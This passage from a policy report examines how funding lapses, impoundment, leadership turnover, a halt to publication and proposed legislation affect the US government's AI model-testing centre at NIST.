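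An administration can get around this timetable by asking Congress to cancel money late in the fiscal year. In August 2025 the administration asked Congress to cancel about $4.9 billion in foreign aid, much of which would expire before the 45 days were over. The Supreme Court let the administration keep withholding the money while the litigation continued. The same tactic would work poorly against NIST, whose research money doesn't expire. But without an expiry date, officials also have no deadline for letting NIST spend it.

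The centre's funding is also less secure because it is set at "up to" $10 million. If the Commerce Department spent only $4 million on the centre and the rest on other AI research at NIST, it could plausibly argue that it had not impounded anything. A minimum, such as "not less than $10 million", would be much harder to get round, especially if Congress put it in the law and not only in the accompanying statement.

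Delayed funding can do damage even when the total stays the same. NIST's 2026 appropriation became law in January. In March, Gates and Szakal listed the agency's spending plan for the year as under executive branch review, and their June slides still did, with less than four months of the fiscal year left. A long review leaves NIST less time to hire specialists and sign contracts that year, although its type of funding lets it do so the following year.

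The Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* describes growing concern in Congress about science agencies that delay, redirect or fail to spend their money. The foundation is an advocacy group that opposes the administration's science cuts. It reports that the Senate's draft bills for fiscal 2027 respond in part by requiring agencies to tell Congress more about their spending plans. That would help Congress notice delays sooner, but Congress would still have to make the administration end them.

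### Industry fees

Fees are an appealing way to pay for AI testing because a few wealthy companies build most frontier models. However, the centre would need a law that lets it keep the fees, since federal agencies must otherwise pass the money they receive to the Treasury. The House bill contains one such permission, for $20 million in fees at the International Trade Administration.

The US Patent and Trademark Office covers essentially all its costs with fees. For 2027, the House bill would allow it to spend up to $5.16 billion, with an estimated taxpayer contribution of zero. The office stayed open during the 2025 shutdown by spending fees left over from earlier years, because it needs an appropriations law to spend the current year's fees. Income above the annual limit goes into a reserve fund. To use that money, the office must send the appropriations committees a spending plan and follow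 the procedure for moving money between programmes.

Since 1992, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has charged drug companies to review their products. During a funding lapse, its staff can use leftover fees to continue reviews already under way. But the agency can't collect fees for a new fiscal year until Congress passes an appropriation, so in the 2025 shutdown it couldn't accept new drug applications that required a fee. An AI testing office with the same rules would finish evaluating the models it already had but turn away any submitted during the lapse.

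The Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers nearly all its budget from the companies it licenses, but it still needs Congress to appropriate the money. During the October 2013 shutdown, it operated on leftover funds for a little over a week, then furloughed about 90% of its staff and kept mainly inspectors and emergency personnel.

In all three cases, a saved balance kept people at work. Fees protect an agency better when it has permanent authority to spend them. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, charges those banks fees and can spend the money without an annual vote, so a funding lapse doesn't close it.

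Critics of fees argue that an agency will become too lenient with the companies that pay for it, and the FDA's experience gives them some support. Every five years, the agency negotiates fees and review deadlines with the industry before Congress renews the fee programme. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), by Daniel Carpenter and colleagues, found that drugs approved shortly before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later. FDA staff disputed the data. If the finding is right, the damage came from the deadlines attached to the fees, and an AI developer waiting to release a model would probably want deadlines too.

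AI has fewer payers than medicine, which makes the problem worse. If the five companies with testing agreements voluntarily split the centre's $15 million budget equally, one that disliked its results could withdraw $3 million, a fifth of the total. A compulsory levy would be much safer, particularly if Congress set it by formula and charged the same amount whatever the evaluators found. Developers could still lobby Congress to lower it, but they already have influence over an office that can test their models only with their consent. The centre would still need some appropriated money to assess foreign models and write public standards, because the developers paying the fees would have little interest in that work.

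### Central bank money and an unwilling director

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which supervises banks and lenders on behalf of their customers, gets its money from the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Congress set it up this way in 2010 to keep the agency out of annual budget fights. Each quarter the director requests what the bureau needs, up to a legal cap. The Supreme Court upheld this arrangement 7–2 in 2024, so Congress could probably fund an AI oversight body in a similar way.

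A funding lapse does not close the CFPB, but a change of leadership hurt it. In February 2025 Russell Vought, who also heads the White House budget office, became its acting director. He told staff to stop work and informed the Federal Reserve that he would not request money for the next quarter, because the bureau already held more than $700 million. In April the bureau's leaders tried to dismiss about 1,500 of its roughly 1,700 employees, and the staff union fought the cuts in court.

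In July 2025 Congress lowered the cap on the bureau's funding by almost half. In November, government lawyers argued that the Federal Reserve could pay the bureau only out of profits, and that the Federal Reserve had none. A federal judge rejected that argument on 30 December, and the bureau asked for money again in January 2026.

Vought used the reserve that would have carried the CFPB through a crisis as his reason for not requesting more money. The US centre faces this risk too, though a balance of $2.5 million is much harder to call excessive than one of $700 million. If a fixed transfer arrived without a request, the director could no longer block funding by not asking for it, but could still leave the money unspent or stop the staff from working. The US centre would be especially exposed because its director reports to officials whom the President can dismiss at will.

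### Budgets that renew themselves

When the European Union's budget is late, a treaty rule known as provisional twelfths lets its institutions keep operating. Each month, they may spend up to one-twelfth of the previous year's amount for each chapter of the budget, but no more than one-twelfth of the amount in the new draft. The rule covers the European Commission, including its AI Office.

If a budget chapter had €12 million last year and the draft budget gives it €18 million, the Commission can spend €1 million a month until the budget passes. If the draft gives it only €6 million, the limit falls to €500,000 a month. The Council, which represents the member governments, can approve extra spending, and the European Parliament can reduce the extra amount. The rule protects existing staff well but holds back an office that needs to grow, much as a continuing resolution does.

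Some American states have similar rules. In Wisconsin, the old budget continues until the state passes a new one. Members of Congress have proposed several federal versions. The Prevent Government Shutdowns Act would renew funding two weeks at a time and restrict members' travel and other business until they finished the budget. A proposal from former Senator Rob Portman would have cut funding by 1% after 120 days and by another 1% every 90 days after that. For a centre with $10 million a year, each cut would be about $100,000, less than the salary of one senior scientist in NIST's 2027 request.

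Opponents argue that automatic funding would weaken Congress, whose control over spending is its main check on the executive branch. If money continued without a vote, members would have less reason to finish the annual spending bills. Those who liked last year's budget could refuse to negotiate, and a President could veto a new budget to keep the old one. Programmes that no longer deserved funding would also take longer to lose it.

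These are good reasons to be wary of an automatic budget for the whole government. But the present system doesn't leave control with Congress either, since the administration found money for soldiers and homeland security during recent lapses. A narrow rule would also take much less control from Congress than a general one. It could cover only model evaluation and urgent incidents, at the previous year's rate, for no more than 90 days. At the centre's 2026 appropriation, that would cost at most $2.5 million, and Congress could still vote to end the programme.

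## Lost directors, lost staff and changed instructions

The US centre's funding has been much steadier than its leadership and instructions. Its $10 million appropriation for 2026 matched those of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. At least three directors left between February 2025 and July 2026, one after four days. In June 2026 White House officials reportedly told the centre to stop publishing its evaluations, and by November they had reportedly asked its officials to report to the White House informally.

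### Cuts and vacancies in 2025

Elizabeth Kelly, the centre's first director, left in February 2025, a few weeks after President Trump took office. She had come from the Biden White House, so the change of administration was a natural time to leave. The remaining staff were more at risk of losing their jobs than most federal workers because nearly all were new.

On Trump's first day, the government's personnel office sent agencies a memo suggesting that they consider dismissing "probationary" employees. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On the US AI Safety Institute* (2025) explains that these are recent hires, people who have moved between agencies and some newly promoted managers, and that the label has nothing to do with misconduct. Agencies can dismiss them much more easily than other career staff. The centre was about fifteen months old, so most of its career employees were probably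 still on probation. Early press reports said NIST was preparing to dismiss close to 500 people, but later accounts said it dismissed about 70.

NIST was also short of permanent managers. In June, NIST (2025) presented the centre's new name in a slide deck that also listed an acting chief financial officer, an acting chief counsel and acting heads of the facilities and standards coordination offices. The centre gets all of these services from NIST. An acting chief counsel can approve an agreement with a developer, but may be more reluctant than a permanent one to approve an unusual agreement.

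The next cuts came during the shutdown that autumn. Furloughs end when funding returns, but the administration also used the lapse to lay staff off permanently. In a filing, the White House budget office counted about 600 layoffs across the Commerce Department after 1 October. A department official told Axios the number was nearer 440 but could not explain the difference.

At NIST, the layoffs affected the Manufacturing Extension Partnership, which helps small manufacturers with technology and cybersecurity, and the Baldrige programme, which helps organisations improve their management. The President's budget had already proposed ending both, so the administration seems to have used the shutdown to carry out cuts it wanted anyway. Axios doesn't list the centre among the offices affected, but Commerce's export control bureau lost staff who answered companies' compliance questions and dealt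 with Silicon Valley.

In mid-October a federal judge temporarily blocked the layoffs. The law that ended the shutdown then ordered agencies to reverse layoffs made during the lapse and barred new ones until 30 January 2026. But an employee who receives a layoff notice may well take another job before a court or Congress acts, and a reinstatement order can't force that person to return.

### Three heads in four months

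In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead the centre, but Burns left after four days. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) first reported the department's account, that Burns was still "in the onboarding process" when it decided to appoint Chris Fall. The Washington Post, as summarised by MeriTalk, reported instead that the White House asked Burns to resign after realising that Burns had worked for Anthropic.

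Anthropic was in a dispute with the administration at the time. It had refused the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and the defence secretary had declared it a supply chain risk. A company's recent employee arguably shouldn't test that company's models, and agencies usually handle this by having the employee step aside from those tests. Neither account suggests that anyone tried this with Burns.

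Fall was a more conventional choice. Johnson's *Director of Commerce AI standards office out after three months* reports that he had run the Energy Department's Office of Science, worked on defence programmes in the White House science office and served as acting chief scientist at the Office of Naval Research. Twelve days after Mitchell reported the appointment, Commerce announced its new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). Twelve days is too short to negotiate three such agreements from scratch, so the centre's staff and lawyers had presumably kept working on them while the department changed its mind about the director.

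On 20 July the department confirmed that Fall was resigning. An official told Axios that the appointment had always been temporary, though the department's April announcement had called Fall "the next Director" and given no end date. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* counts Fall as the third testing chief to leave in about a year. That count probably includes Kelly, who had left seventeen months earlier.

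Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, took over as acting head. Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, had been at NIST for three weeks. The department expected to announce a permanent director within weeks but had not done so by early November.

### What a director takes away

The centre kept its legal authority to sign agreements after Fall resigned, and Raman, as director of NIST, has at least as much formal power over it as Fall had. But Raman has limited time to settle a question such as the terms of one model test, because the director also has to deal with everything else at NIST, including the administration's plan to cut the agency's budget by more than half. Because Raman runs both NIST and the centre, the centre also has nobody whose main job is to argue its case to the director of NIST.

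Developers' trust in the centre is harder to assess. Developers need to believe that the people testing their models will keep the results confidential and will still be there to discuss them. Between April and July, they dealt with three heads of the centre. Anthropic had the most reason to withdraw, since the White House had reportedly rejected a director for having worked there, but the company kept its agreement. Its staff may have trusted the centre's evaluators regardless of the politics, or it may not have wanted another fight with the government.

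Burns's removal probably did its clearest damage to recruitment. Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, told a House hearing in July that model testers are especially hard to hire because they can easily earn more in the private sector. He wanted talented people to come for "tours of duty". But many of the best testers learn the work at the companies that build frontier models, and a candidate from one of those companies now has reason to wonder whether the job will last a week. NIST has asked Congress for 34 more posts at the centre, and a permanent director would normally do much of the recruiting for them.

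Security clearances add further delay, because the government can take months to investigate people before giving them access to classified information. Fall had held defence posts and may have needed less time. A director who comes straight from a company could spend much of a three-month tenure unable to read the centre's most sensitive results. Newly hired specialists can face the same wait.

Directors who leave so soon take relatively little unwritten knowledge with them. The evaluators have most of it. They know, for example, which engineer at a developer will answer a technical question on a Sunday, or that a model once failed a test because of a broken file rather than a lack of skill. Transformer describes the centre's technical staff as some of the strongest in Washington and names Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, as its head of AI safety. Losing one of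 the leading evaluators could set back testing more than Fall's resignation did. This may already have happened, since the Associated Press mentions "departures" from the centre without specifying them.

Some career staff at NIST have also lost job protection. In June 2026 Trump moved about 8,000 federal employees into a category that lets agencies dismiss them at will. AIP's *The Week of June 8, 2026* (2026) lists senior policy advisers at NIST among them. The administration argues that the change makes it easier to deal with poor performance, while unions and congressional Democrats fear political dismissals. Most of the reclassified posts are at or above the top grade of the ordinary federal pay scale. AIP does not mention the centre's engineers, but the advisers who explain test results to political officials could plausibly fall into the new category.

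### The testing that continued

In July, two people familiar with the centre told Transformer that its testing and research were continuing as before, and published material supports this. Later in the summer, Mitchell quoted a statement from Anthropic saying that the centre's researchers had tested both the old and new safeguards on the models that Commerce blocked in June. Commerce lifted the block after about two weeks.

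The centre also completed urgent work in July, the month that Fall resigned. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. Before the end of the month, the centre and its British counterpart tested the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks and published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Under Raman, the centre's partnership with Scale produced its chemistry benchmark in October, as FedScoop reported. On 24 November the centre released draft guidance in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

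It is harder to tell whether the centre is testing as much, or as well, as before. NIST has not updated its count of evaluations since May 2026. Transformer found that OpenAI's safety documents for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses found by UK AISI and none found by the US centre. UK AISI has more than three times the staff, so the gap may have little to do with turnover. Developers may also leave out the centre's findings because of confidentiality.

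### Acting directors and the law

The main US law on acting officials, the Federal Vacancies Reform Act of 1998, covers posts that require a presidential appointment and Senate confirmation. When such a post becomes vacant, the principal deputy normally takes over, though the President may choose another Senate-confirmed official or a sufficiently senior employee of the same agency. An acting official can usually serve for 210 days, and for longer while the Senate considers a nominee. If someone serves unlawfully, decisions that only the holder of that post may make have no legal force.

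The Commerce Department appoints the director of the US centre without a Senate vote, so the Act doesn't apply and the department can leave an acting director in place indefinitely. If the Act did apply, its 210-day period would end in mid-February 2027, and the President would need to nominate someone by then to keep an acting director in the job.

This arrangement lets the department replace a director in a day, as it did in April, without waiting months for the Senate. Raman's decisions are also unlikely to face a legal challenge over how long the post has been vacant. But the arrangement also let the administration discard a director after four days, and it sets no deadline for finding a permanent one. If Raman left NIST, the Act would apply to the vacancy there, because the Senate confirms NIST's director, and the centre would lose its acting head too.

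### Do vacancies make agencies perform worse?

*Do Vacancies Hurt Federal Agency Performance?* (Piper and Lewis, 2023) compared vacancies in Senate-confirmed posts with federal executives' ratings of agency performance. Agencies with vacancies tended to get lower ratings. This correlation could run partly the other way, since good candidates may avoid an agency already in trouble. Executives may also give an agency a low rating because the vacancy itself annoys them.

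An older study, Lewis's *Testing Pendleton's Premise* (2007), used a less subjective measure, the grades that the George W. Bush administration gave federal programmes for their management. Programmes under career managers scored higher than those under political appointees. The career managers had usually stayed longer and had more experience in the same bureau, and both were associated with better grades. The appointees tended to have more education and more varied careers, but neither was associated with better grades. By that standard, the centre's three-month directorship is a bad sign, even though Fall had an impressive CV.

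Better causal evidence comes from Brazil. *Political Turnover, Bureaucratic Turnover, and the Quality of Public Services* (Akhtari, Moreira and Trucco, 2022) compares towns where the mayor's party narrowly lost an election with towns where it narrowly won, which should be alike in most other ways. Where a new party took over, the town replaced more of its school staff, and pupils' test scores fell by 0.05 to 0.08 standard deviations, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 47th or 48th. Scores showed no such fall in local schools outside the mayor's control.

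The effect is small, and teaching children is very different from testing AI models. Turnover in Brazil extended below the mayor to headteachers and classroom staff, while the US centre has so far lost mainly its directors. If its evaluators stay, the damage may remain modest. But the centre is much smaller than a town's school system, so a single departure could remove a whole area of expertise.

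### The order to stop publishing

On 9 June 2026 the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that administration officials had told the centre to pause its public reports on AI models (summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*). Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was reportedly one of these officials. They were worried that people could use models such as Anthropic's Mythos for cyberattacks or to develop biological weapons, and they wanted the pause to last while agencies carried out a new executive order. The centre could keep testing models and sharing results inside the government.

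A White House spokeswoman replied only that many agencies were contributing to the President's AI agenda. Some officials reportedly objected that the new order gave another group work that the centre was already doing.

The Associated Press's November statement that the centre "has stopped publishing its research" is too broad. The Kimi K3 assessment appeared no more than seven weeks after the instruction, and the centre has since issued draft guidance. Its reports on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 both concern Chinese models. The exceptions fit a restriction aimed mainly at reports on American models, though no official has publicly described the rule.

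Some results on Chinese models seem to be missing too. In its AI Action Plan, the administration told the centre to study whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points and to publish the results "as appropriate". Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, wrote to the commerce secretary in August that the centre had reportedly dropped this material from its latest evaluations. Khanna asked for answers by 1 September on whether the centre would test future Chinese models for propaganda and censorship. Khanna also asked the secretary to justify the reported ousting of Burns and Fall, the removal of documents about the testing agreements and the halt to reports.

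### The June executive order

Trump signed the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June, a week before the news of the halt. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities. The NSA is the Pentagon's electronic intelligence and code-breaking agency, and its director decides whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model".

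The three agencies also had to design a voluntary review. A developer can ask whether its model is covered and, if so, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. That early release is limited, and the public might get the model later. There is no minimum review period, so a developer could offer three days and still take part. The order also rules out interpreting the review as a compulsory licence.

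An earlier draft would have allowed up to 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, notes that the signed version also added the commerce secretary to the officials whom the three agencies must consult. The secretary takes part through the director of NIST, which gives Commerce a say but no control. The order does not mention the centre by name.

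The order could make cyber testing more resilient, because the NSA has far more people and computing power than the centre and could continue testing if the centre lost its key staff. The order would help much less with other dangers. The threshold for a covered model depends only on cyber capabilities, so a model that was unusually helpful with pathogens but mediocre at hacking would fall outside the review. The government would still rely heavily on the centre for chemistry and biology. The arrangement also depends on "the availability of appropriations", so a funding lapse could interrupt the 30 days here as well.

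The order does not ban public reports. It tells the agencies to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The 60 days ended on 1 August. If the halt was meant to last only while agencies set up the new system, officials should by now be able to say when it will end.

### Should the results be public?

Secrecy has a purpose in this work. A detailed account of how a model broke into a test network would help attackers choose a model and might teach them a method. Publishing test questions also makes the tests less useful. These concerns are greatest when a model is unreleased or its developer hasn't yet fixed the weakness.

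The security reasons for halting publication are weaker once a model is on sale, because attackers can then try it themselves and developers already publish many of their own test results. The centre could wait until a developer had fixed a flaw, then report how serious it was without revealing the method. Officials would find it difficult to defend a halt on security grounds if they had not first considered such a delay.

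In a letter on 26 June, Senator Budd, a Republican, asked the White House to let the centre publish its findings "to the extent possible", which allows some secrecy (Budd, 2026). He supported the NSA's new role and wanted it to work with the centre. But he argued that published findings help outside researchers and testing organisations improve their own work, and that the centre had used its reports to warn American businesses about security flaws in models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer.

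Anthropic said that the centre's researchers agreed its safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". That may be a fair summary, but the public heard it from the company whose product the centre had tested. A report from the centre could have told the public how long the researchers spent trying to get round the safeguards and whether any attempt succeeded. Without such a report, a developer can choose to disclose only favourable opinions.

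### Reporting to the White House

The plan to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, which The Information reported in October, followed months of White House involvement. According to Reuters, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre about six months earlier, which would have been around April, when Burns was removed. The three officials would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official gave poor coordination with the Commerce Department as the reason.

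The June letter about the centre's reports was an earlier hint of this arrangement. Budd addressed it to Cairncross and Kratsios and sent only a copy to Lutnick, the centre's official superior.

Two former government officials described the informal reporting line to the Associated Press in November, and ABC News carried the account in *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). Critics feared that political officials could soften or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Supporters thought being closer to the President could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

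The dispute over Mythos and Fable is the supporters' best example. Fall reportedly received a briefing on what the technology could do, but the decision came out of a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. An evaluator based at the White House might have had more effect. The argument about money is less convincing. The administration had already asked Congress in April to more than double the centre's budget, and Congress will decide whether to do so.

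The critics worry that political pressure could make officials too lenient with developers, but it could also make them too harsh. This administration has already punished one developer, and it could be tempted to exaggerate a flaw in a model made by a company it dislikes. Neither the Associated Press nor Reuters describes a case in which anyone changed a finding, but the halt to public reports would make such a change harder to detect.

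Moving three senior officials to the White House would also be a large loss for an office with six small teams and an acting director. They could still advise their former colleagues, but a new president usually brings in new White House staff, so their expertise might leave government in January 2029. An informal reporting line can also be difficult to undo, because there may be no written instruction for a later director to withdraw or for Congress to examine.

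The instructions may soon change again. In October Trump made Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, the White House's lead official on AI. DiMolfetta (2026), in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*, reported that a task force under Clayton would have 120 days to study AI's risks and opportunities, so its report should come around the beginning of February 2027.

### How much depends on unnamed sources

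Officials have confirmed who left and who replaced them, but most reporting on the reasons and the White House's role relies on anonymous sources.

| Event in 2026 | Public evidence | Unnamed sources |
|---|---|---|
| Burns's removal, April | Commerce announced Fall as director | The White House objected to past work at Anthropic |
| Publication halt, June | A general White House statement that did not confirm it | Cairncross and others gave the instruction |
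| Fall's resignation, July | Commerce confirmed it | The appointment was always temporary |
| Continued testing | Anthropic's statement and the Kimi K3 assessment | Two people told Transformer that work was continuing |
| Move of three officials, October | None | A White House official described the plan |
| Informal reporting, November | None | Two former officials described the request |

The claims in the last two rows support each other, since different news organisations published them four weeks apart. They could still share a source, and one concerns a plan to move three people while the other concerns a request that officials report informally. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre.

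Staff have good reasons to stay anonymous. In the spring the administration announced plans to make all federal workers sign agreements not to disclose "confidential" information, according to AIP. The two former officials who spoke to the Associated Press withheld their names to protect people still working in government.

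## What a statute can and cannot protect

No statute establishes the US centre, so a commerce secretary could close it with a memorandum. Codifying the centre, or writing it into statute, would remove that option, and the House Science Committee has approved a bill to do so. But a legally secure office can still have no director, no duty to test any particular model and no obligation to publish its findings, so how much a statute protects depends on its individual clauses.

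### Seven clauses and who can enforce them

| Clause | Disruption it blocks | Who can enforce it | How officials can get round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The office exists | Abolition by executive order | Courts; Congress through the budget | Leave it nearly empty, or give its work to someone else |
| Required duties with deadlines | Neglect and quiet redirection | Courts, if the duty is specific | Do the minimum, or miss the date and wait for a lawsuit |
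| Duty to publish | An order to withhold findings | People the law entitles to the information | Classify the findings, or review them indefinitely |
| Direct reports to Congress | Editing by the department | Congressional committees | Send the report late, or clear the text first |
| Director's term and removal rules | Sudden dismissal | The dismissed director, in court | Dismiss the director anyway |
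| Hiring powers | Slow recruitment and low pay | Almost nobody, if the power is optional | Don't use them |
| Multi-year money | A funding lapse | Congress's auditors and the courts | Withhold the money, or spend it slowly |

Courts can help enforce some of these clauses. The Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make decisions, lets a judge compel action that an agency has "unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed". In *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), the Supreme Court limited this to discrete steps that the law requires. A duty to publish a report on each tested model within 60 days of its release would therefore be much easier to enforce than a duty to "conduct evaluations", which leaves so many choices open that a judge would struggle to order any specific step.

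Anyone who sues must also have standing, which requires showing that they were personally injured. If the centre skips an evaluation, it is hard to name anyone it injured by doing so. Being denied information, however, can count as an injury. In *FEC v. Akins* (1998), the Supreme Court let voters sue because they could not get information that, on their reading, a statute required to be public. Later rulings have made such cases harder to win, but outsiders probably still have a better chance of enforcing a duty to publish than any other clause. That duty would also have mattered most in June 2026, when officials reportedly told the centre to stop releasing its reports.

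Enforcing a requirement to report to Congress depends on politics. A committee can hold a hearing, issue a subpoena or cut a budget, but a committee run by the President's party may not want to. The Justice Department has also argued since at least 1982 that Congress can't stop the executive branch from reviewing a subordinate's report before it goes to Congress.

Removal rules have the worst recent record. The law requires a president to give Congress 30 days' notice, with reasons, before removing an inspector general, an official who investigates waste and misconduct inside an agency. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general without giving that notice. A federal judge ruled that September that the dismissals were unlawful but did not reinstate anyone, partly because the President could give notice and dismiss them again a month later if they were reinstated.

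### The AI Security and Innovation Act

Representative Jay Obernolte introduced H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act, on 18 June 2026, and the House Science Committee approved it 29–0 a week later. The text below comes from the committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), which replaced the original wording. The committee then added work on AI agents, on explaining how models reach their outputs, and on AI systems that do AI research.

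The bill protects the centre's existence fairly well. The commerce secretary "shall establish" it within NIST inside 60 days, under another new name, the Center for AI Security and Innovation. A president who disliked it would have to persuade Congress to repeal the law or wait for the section to expire five years after enactment. If the President signed the bill this month, the section would lapse in December 2031, less than three months into the last of the six fiscal years for which it authorises money.

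The director must evaluate American and foreign systems, set up a process for voluntary testing agreements and support NIST's work on standards, but no clause sets a number or a date for the evaluations. The centre does have 180 days to publish a definition of "covered artificial intelligence system", the term on which most of its testing duties depend. It must coordinate the definition with the White House science office, the director of national intelligence and the head of CISA, any of whom could delay it. Until the definition is published, the director could still test "any relevant" system, but it would be hard to show that the law required a particular test. A later director could also narrow these duties by rewriting the definition.

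The bill would change little about what the centre must publish. The director "may" release an evaluation "as the Director determines appropriate", so an order to withhold one would not break the law. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), a draft from 16 June, would have required the centre to publish its standards, guidelines and best practices, but the committee's text dropped that duty six days later.

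A confidentiality clause could make publication harder. The centre may not release information that a developer provides for its work without the developer's consent. Companies need some such assurance before they hand over an unreleased model with its safeguards off. But nearly everything in a pre-release evaluation depends on access the developer gave, so a company that disliked the results could argue that they contain its information. A better clause would keep weights, trade secrets and unfixed flaws confidential, but state that the centre's own conclusions belong to the government.

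The bill would give the director a legal right to join any White House process on AI policy and to send assessments straight to the National Security Council. That right is useful after a year in which the main complaint was about the centre's influence. The director would have no direct channel to Congress, and the secretary would report to it each year on the centre's budget, goals and staffing gaps.

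The rules on leadership would not have prevented any of the departures in 2026. The secretary must appoint a director within three months of enactment, and the director must have suitable experience. The rules set no fixed term, no restriction on dismissal and no deadline for filling the post again. The secretary could appoint someone on day 89, dismiss them four days later and leave an acting head in place until the law expired.

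The hiring provisions are stronger. The secretary could hire up to 15 scientific and technical staff outside the usual civil service rules and pay them as much as the Vice President earns. But NIST wants to add 34 posts, so it would still fill most of them through ordinary hiring.

The bill authorises $20 million a year and makes no provision for a funding lapse. It doesn't specify how long the money remains available, though NIST can usually carry over unspent funds. In the House Science Committee, members offered and then withdrew three relevant amendments. One would have raised the authorisation to $100 million, another would have let the centre hire as many technical experts as it needed, and a third dealt with appropriations and the repayment of loans.

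Roll Call reported that Obernolte called $20 million "insufficient" but told the committee that nobody could yet know the right figure. Transformer attributed the figure to a House rule that prevents members from authorising new money above a ceiling, which was $20 million for the centre. Brian Babin, the committee's Republican chair, supported a higher figure and promised to work on it before the bill went further.

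AIP's bill tracker, *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), lists no action on the bill after the committee vote in June. None of the eleven AI bills that cleared House committees over the summer had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

### The larger bills

H.R. 9363 grew out of a more ambitious discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in June. The draft lost most of its Democratic support because it would have limited state AI laws, and nobody introduced it. In July Obernolte and Trahan introduced a different bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would place federal rules for developers under a new Commerce Department official.

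| | H.R. 9363, committee text | Great American AI Act, draft | FRONTIER Act, July version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | The US centre, inside NIST | The US centre, under the secretary | A new under secretary for AI security |
| Authorised money | $20 million a year, 2027–2032 | $100 million a year, 2027–2029 | None |
| Fees | None | From auditors and large developers | Very limited |
| Special technical hires | Up to 15 | No limit | No special power |
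| Fixed term for the head | No | No | No |

The Great American AI Act draft has the best protection against a shutdown. The centre's director could charge fees to large developers and to the private auditors the centre would license, and spend them "without further appropriation and without fiscal year limitation". Staff paid from those fees could work through a funding lapse for as long as the balance lasted. The director would also report directly to Congress and have to publish periodic summaries of the auditors' findings.

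The fee power has three weaknesses. The director "may" charge fees, so an unwilling director could choose not to, much as the CFPB's acting head declined to request money. Setting the fees requires a full public rulemaking, so little money would arrive in the first year. The entire section, including the fee power, expires after three years.

The July FRONTIER Act would create a powerful office but provide almost nothing to support it. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) describes an under secretary who would write the rules, receive incident reports and license private evaluators, with three sets of rules due in 180 days. The position comes from one line in the bill's definitions. A LessWrong critique, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, points out that the bill authorises no money and gives the office no special hiring powers.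 Its author expected an "unprepared, underpowered office" and doubted that starting a new one would work better than using the existing centre. The critique also mentions that Paul Christiano, the centre's head of AI safety, had recently left, and a statute can do little to keep a particular expert.

The July bill had three sponsors from each party and went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). Trahan has since revised it without Obernolte, although the two are still talking. Hashim, Irwin and Ford reported on 4 December that the revised version is one of three serious proposals before Congress (*The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). The others are Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two House Democrats and one Republican, and none of the three is law.

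All three would put a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but a funding lapse would affect them differently. Under the MONITOR Act, a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. If the people who grant approvals are on furlough, the release is either delayed or goes ahead without approval, and the bill's drafters should decide which. Delay is safer, and it would give some of the country's richest companies a reason to want the office open. But those companies would push just as hard for a rule that counts a model as approved if the office doesn't respond.

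Much of the testing under the MONITOR and revised FRONTIER Acts could continue during a government shutdown because private organisations would do it. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies, which would give the government better knowledge of the models, but those evaluators would normally have to stop work during a funding lapse. The commerce secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt a model, while most of the other measures would take 18 months to take effect. Until then, the government could have the power to stop models without the testing programme it needs to use that power well.

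Anthropic has circulated its own bill, which Politico published in October. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), evaluators would need no licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that a catastrophic risk was imminent. Closing a federal licensing office would disrupt such a system less. But the system would need government lawyers and technical witnesses at very short notice, and a court would probably struggle to judge a case without recent government tests. Anthropic said it would rewrite the parts that override state laws.

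### Who can dismiss a regulator

For most of the past century, Congress protected regulatory agencies by putting several members in charge of each one and forbidding the President to dismiss those members without good reason. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) traces the rise and fall of this arrangement.

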